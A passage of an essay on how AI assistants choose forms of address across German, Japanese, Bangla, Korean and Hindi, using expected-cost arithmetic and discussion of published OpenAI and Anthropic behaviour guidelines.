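| Polite | Mokuyōbi no uchiawase desu ga, kin'yōbi ni henkō dekimasu ka? | About Thursday's meeting, can we change it to Friday? |
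| Polite and humble | Mokuyōbi no uchiawase desu ga, kin'yōbi ni henkō shite itadakemasen deshō ka? | About Thursday's meeting, might we ask you to change it to Friday? |

The sales manager probably wants a short, friendly email, which in Japanese can mean leaving out the stock opening phrases but keeping the polite endings. The plain version suits Mr Satō only if the two are friends. His last email to the manager would be better evidence than any general rule, so an assistant with access to it should check it first. Otherwise, the assistant can draft the polite version and add a line in English explaining how relaxed it sounds, because a user who can't read Japanese can't tell whether the tone is wrong.

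### Choosing when nobody has said

For the assistant's own replies, a designer can treat the default as a guess about which form the user prefers. Let *p* be the probability that a user prefers the V form, *a* the penalty for unwanted familiarity (the assistant says *du* to somebody who wanted *Sie*) and *b* the penalty for unwanted distance (it says *Sie* to somebody who wanted *du*). A correct guess carries no penalty.

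If the assistant says *du*, it is wrong with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *pa*. If it says *Sie*, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*b*. *Sie* is the better choice when

(1 − *p*)*b* < *pa*, which is the same as *p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*).

Suppose unwanted familiarity is three times as bad as unwanted distance, so *a* = 3 and *b* = 1. The threshold is then 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25.

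| Chance that the user prefers *Sie* | Expected cost of saying *Sie* | Expected cost of saying *du* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.80 |

In the third row, most users prefer *du*, but the assistant should still say *Sie*. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, suggests imagining 1,000 users sending the same message, because a decision about how to reply works more like a policy than a single choice. If 400 of them want *Sie*, always using *du* bothers those 400 by 3 points each, or 1,200 in total. Always using *Sie* bothers the other 600 by 1 point each, or 600 in total.

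The 3 is the weak point of this calculation, because no experiment has measured *a* and *b*. A designer who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad gets a threshold of 0.5, and so would use *du* for the same 1,000 people. Working backwards from *p* is easier. The two forms are equally good when *a*/*b* = (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 1.5 when *p* is 0.4. The designer then only has to judge whether an unwanted *du* is more than 1.5 times as bad as an unwanted *Sie*.

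The Swiss experiment with the chatbot Mia doesn't settle that. German speakers slightly preferred *du*, which makes 0.4 a reasonable guess for *p*, but the pronoun had no overall effect on their ratings. Perhaps neither mistake matters much in the first few minutes.

How much each mistake matters also depends on the product. In an app for skateboarders, *Sie* may be the more embarrassing mistake. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the threshold rises to 0.75, so the app should say *du* unless more than three-quarters of its users want *Sie*. An undertaker's website should probably use a threshold well below 0.25.

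Bangla has a middle form, *tumi*, which looks like a natural compromise but often isn't. Suppose a form that is one step too familiar costs 3, one that is one step too distant costs 1, and *apni* costs 2 when the user wanted *tui*. If 50% of users want *apni*, 40% *tumi* and 10% *tui*, the expected costs are

- *apni*: 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.6
- *tumi*: 0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.6

*Tumi* becomes the better of the two only when fewer than 25% of users want *apni*, the same threshold as in German.

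### When a mistake is easy to correct

These figures apply when the user puts up with the wrong form for a whole conversation. If the conversation has ten replies, an unwanted *du* carries a penalty of 0.3 per reply and an unwanted *Sie* 0.1. If the product has a visible switch and users press it after the first reply, the penalty for each mistake falls to a tenth of its previous value. The threshold stays at 0.25 because both penalties fall by the same proportion, but a wrong default does much less harm. When 40% of users want *Sie*, the expected penalty for starting with it falls from 0.6 to 0.06.

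The threshold moves when one mistake is easier to correct than the other. A user who gets an unwanted *Sie* can offer the *du*, which is friendly. Asking for *Sie* after a *du* sounds like a rebuke, so some people will put up with the *du* for all ten replies. In that case *a* stays at 3 but *b* is only 0.1, so the threshold drops to 0.1/3.1, or about 3%. On those figures the assistant should use *Sie* at first with almost everybody.

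That result assumes that people make the correction. If only one in five does, *b* is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.82 and the threshold is about 21%, hardly lower than before. A designer who starts with *Sie* because users can always change it should check how many do. A silent switch might also spare people the embarrassment of asking for *Sie*, which would lower *a* and weaken the case for starting formally.

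We can use the same figures to decide when to ask first, which is better than guessing if the question would burden the user less than the better guess. With *p* at 0.4 and no switch, the better guess has an expected burden of 0.6, so a quick question may be worthwhile. With the switch, the burden is 0.06, and most people would find the question more annoying than the occasional wrong pronoun.

None of this applies to the email once the manager has sent it. Mr Satō can't change its level of politeness, and a second email apologising for the verb endings in the first would make things worse. Asking the user which level to use is therefore reasonable before a message to a client, even though it would be fussy at the start of a chat.

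### What the companies have published

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company's models should behave, makes a professional tone the default. Under this default, the assistant should sound like a colleague and not a close friend, without "assuming familiarity or closeness". Its replies should be polite enough for the user to show to a teacher or doctor.

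In German, those descriptions lead to different pronouns. More than half of Kretzenbacher's interviewees in each city exchanged *du* with all their colleagues, so an assistant that talks like a colleague might well say *du*, while one that doesn't assume closeness would say *Sie*. The two descriptions don't conflict in English, and OpenAI's passage on professional tone has no rule for pronouns.

Developers and users can change the tone with an instruction, and users can also change it by how they write. When a user types "yooooooooo", OpenAI counts "Yo! What's up?" as a good reply and "Hello! How can I assist you today?" as too formal. This example is weak support for mirroring a German user's *du*, because nearly every German types *du*, while "yooooooooo" is an unusual greeting that shows what kind of conversation the user wants.

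OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default tone as a best guess that can shift in response to hints, while a default such as truthfulness should change only when somebody explicitly asks. OpenAI would presumably treat *du* and *Sie* as tone. There is a case for requiring an explicit request in German, because *du* also implies something about the relationship and is hard to take back. The rules for voice conversations are already stricter, because the assistant shouldn't change how it speaks partway through unless the user asks. A Japanese voice assistant that followed this closely couldn't switch between polite and plain endings as people do.

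OpenAI also warns against guessing a person's culture. In its example, a user who appears on video in traditional clothing asks for dinner recipes. The assistant should ask about preferred cuisines and ingredients rather than suggest dishes to match the outfit. Guessing the user's language from the clothes and calling them "auntie" in it would be a similar mistake.

OpenAI has revised the document twice since then. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the update of 18 December 2025 added principles for users under 18, and the update of 18 August 2026 covered, among other things, appropriate relationships between the assistant and teenagers. The notes mention no change to the default tone, though both updates included small edits that the notes don't list.

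The August change could affect the Korean boy. If he asks for the *hae* speech style, the assistant can use it. If he asks it to call him *oppa*, the assistant would be taking on a younger female character, possibly a romantic one, because girls and women use the word for an older brother, an older male friend or a boyfriend. It could decline the kinship term and still use the *hae* verb endings.

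In one of Anthropic's examples of conflicting instructions, a developer has told Claude to use only formal English, and a user writes in French. Anthropic wants Claude to work out whether the developer cared about the English or only about the formality, and suggests replying formally in both languages if that remains unclear. A formal French reply would normally use *vous*, although the example doesn't mention pronouns. Claude should also avoid unfounded assumptions about a user's age, so it shouldn't choose between Korean *hae* and *haeyo* based on a few spelling mistakes.

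Anthropic uses Claude's constitution directly in training, including to rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). A sentence in it about forms of address could therefore influence which German or Korean replies the model learns to produce.

Anthropic also publishes the system prompts (standing instructions) for its own apps. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, asks for a warm tone and tells Claude to treat people as capable adults unless it suspects that they are minors. Claude should try to answer an ambiguous question before asking what the user meant, and users can save preferences about tone. The instructions on tone don't cover forms of address. The German web page that introduces the prompt uses a *du* command, *Sieh dir … an* ("Take a look at…"), but it is addressed to readers of the company's technical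 documentation and doesn't show how Claude should address a pensioner.

Both companies generally put the developer's instructions above the user's. Suppose a furniture shop has told its assistant to say *du* to everyone, and the retired teacher writes *Bitte siezen Sie mich* ("Please call me *Sie*"). On a strict reading, the assistant should keep saying *du*. But OpenAI tells the model to consider the intention behind an instruction. The shop probably chose *du* to sound friendly, and it is very unlikely to want the assistant to keep using it with a customer who has just objected.

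Anthropic adds that Claude should ignore a developer's instruction to disrespect users in ways they wouldn't want. A furniture shop's use of *du* isn't disrespectful by itself, but continuing to use it after the customer has asked for *Sie* comes much closer. A developer who wants one form whatever the customer asks for should say so in the instructions and have a better reason than consistency.

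### Customs that rank people

Following custom is harder to defend when the custom gives some people less respect than others, as when Hindi-speaking husbands said T to their wives, who said V back. Similarly, a Korean adult may say *hae* to a teenager who has to answer in *haeyo*.

The case for following such customs starts with their effect on the user. A grandmother feels slighted when a stranger calls her *tumi*, whatever the designer thinks about hierarchy. She didn't ask a foreign software company to reform her language, and a company that serves millions of people influences their manners more than one rude shop assistant does.

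That influence is also a reason not to follow local custom. An assistant that repeats an unequal custom millions of times helps preserve it. It may also have learned the inequality from text that nobody chose as a model of good manners, such as Hindi Wikipedia biographies, which use honorifics more often for men than for women. Communities also disagree about their own customs. Some young Indian couples had dropped the unequal forms by 1960, so a designer who follows "the Indian custom" may be siding with one generation against another.

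An assistant speaking in its own voice can avoid much of this by using the respectful form with every adult. A Bangla assistant that says *apni* to both the company director and the cleaner ranks neither above the other, and the director is still addressed with respect. German *Sie* is evidence against the objection that a form everyone receives no longer honours anybody. Strangers use it with adults of every rank, and many of those adults still mind when it is missing.

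The policy makes the assistant too polite to people who want *tumi*, and it still requires deciding when childhood ends. It also doesn't help with Vietnamese kinship terms, where the assistant has to fall back on *bạn* or find out more about the user.

A translation should preserve any unequal respect in the original. If a husband in a Hindi film says *tum* to his wife and she answers with *aap*, a German version with *du* on both sides hides a difference the director put there. A translator who can't reproduce the difference naturally can add a note or show it in other wording. But when the assistant writes a biography itself, it should show equal respect. If it uses *ve* for a male doctor in Hindi, it should use *ve* for a female one.

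### Guessing from a name

An assistant can infer which form to use from a name, as with *Arnab Roy* and Bangla kinship terms. People make such inferences all the time, and a human assistant who ignored an obvious clue would seem slow-witted. Refusing to guess can also favour the majority, because the form that designers regard as neutral is often the one most people use.

A first name can be a misleading guide to a user's sex. *Andrea* is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany, so a system that guesses from the name may greet an Italian man living in Munich with *Guten Tag, Frau Rossi* ("Good day, Mrs Rossi"). *Guten Tag, Andrea Rossi* is a bit stiff but doesn't require a guess.

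We can adapt the earlier calculation to compare a guess with the neutral greeting. Suppose the right title is worth 1 more than the neutral greeting and the wrong title is worth 9 less. If *q* is the chance of guessing correctly, guessing is better on average when *q* > 9(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 0.9. A system that is right 95% of the time would gain an average of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 per greeting by guessing.

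The average hides how the mistakes are distributed. A wrong guess about *du* and *Sie* could happen to anyone, but Andrea Rossi repeatedly gets the wrong title because the assistant guesses from his name. People who have changed religion or gender may have the same problem, and for them the mistake can be painful or expose something private. The 95% who benefit get a slightly more natural greeting, which seems a poor reason to misaddress the same people every time, even if the net effect is positive.

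This argument doesn't apply to what users say about themselves. A user who signs a message *Oma Inge, 81* ("Grandma Inge, 81") has given her age, so an assistant can take it into account without making an unfounded assumption. But it shouldn't conclude that she wants it to call her *Oma*.

### When the words go to someone else

Mr Satō hasn't agreed to a casual email, and he can't tell the assistant how he likes to be addressed. The sales manager can reasonably reply that the relationship is theirs to manage, since they will sign the email and they know how close the two of them are. If the two are old friends, an assistant that insisted on the formal *itadakemasen deshō ka* would embarrass them both.

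A less innocent example is a landlord who asks for a Bangla message that calls an adult tenant *tui*. The landlord may have known the tenant since childhood, or may want to humiliate him. Anthropic wants Claude to be considerate both towards people whose instructions it follows and towards others whose interests it should weigh. Claude therefore has reason to mention how the message will probably sound, but it doesn't have to treat the tenant's likely preference as an instruction.

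Refusing over a pronoun alone would be excessive, because the assistant usually can't tell a childhood friend from a bully, and the landlord can change *apni* to *tui* in a few seconds. The strongest reason to refuse would be something else in the message, such as a threat to the tenant, which politer pronouns wouldn't make acceptable.

An assistant should change less of what a speaker says when it interprets live. If the landlord says *tui* to the tenant while the assistant interprets for a visiting housing officer, a courteous substitute would hide evidence of how the landlord behaves. The officer needs to know that the landlord used a form that can insult an adult, even if the assistant has to explain it because English has no matching pronoun.

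### Whose idea of respect

Custom and the user's wish often lead to the same form. German custom lets the older person offer *du*, so if the retired teacher writes *Sie können ruhig du zu mir sagen* ("Feel free to call me *du*"), an assistant that obeys him is also following custom.

Local custom and the user's instruction conflict when custom doesn't let the user choose how they are spoken to. Suppose an 80-year-old Korean woman asks a young-sounding voice assistant to speak to her in *hae*. Many young Koreans would feel unable to do so, even if she insisted.

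One can argue that the assistant should keep to *haeyo*. Nobody can decide alone what a form means, just as an insult doesn't become polite because the speaker says it is. Custom also protects people who don't speak up. A rule based only on stated wishes would serve confident users best, since they would get the form they like while everyone else got the designer's choice.

The argument for *hae* is that the polite forms exist to honour the listener, so continuing with *haeyo* after she has explained what makes her comfortable puts the custom ahead of her wishes. People rely on the forms' shared meanings when they don't know each other's preferences, but she has told the assistant hers. A young relative might refuse to use *hae* for fear of seeming badly brought up, but this concern doesn't apply to an assistant, which had no upbringing.

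Protecting users who haven't stated a preference is a good reason for a respectful default, but it doesn't justify overruling a user who has stated one. The point about shared meaning is stronger when other people are listening. In a private chat, only she has to understand the *hae* as friendly. If the assistant is a smart speaker in the kitchen, her grandchildren hear a young voice talking to her in a way they aren't allowed to, and their parents may want a say in how it addresses her.
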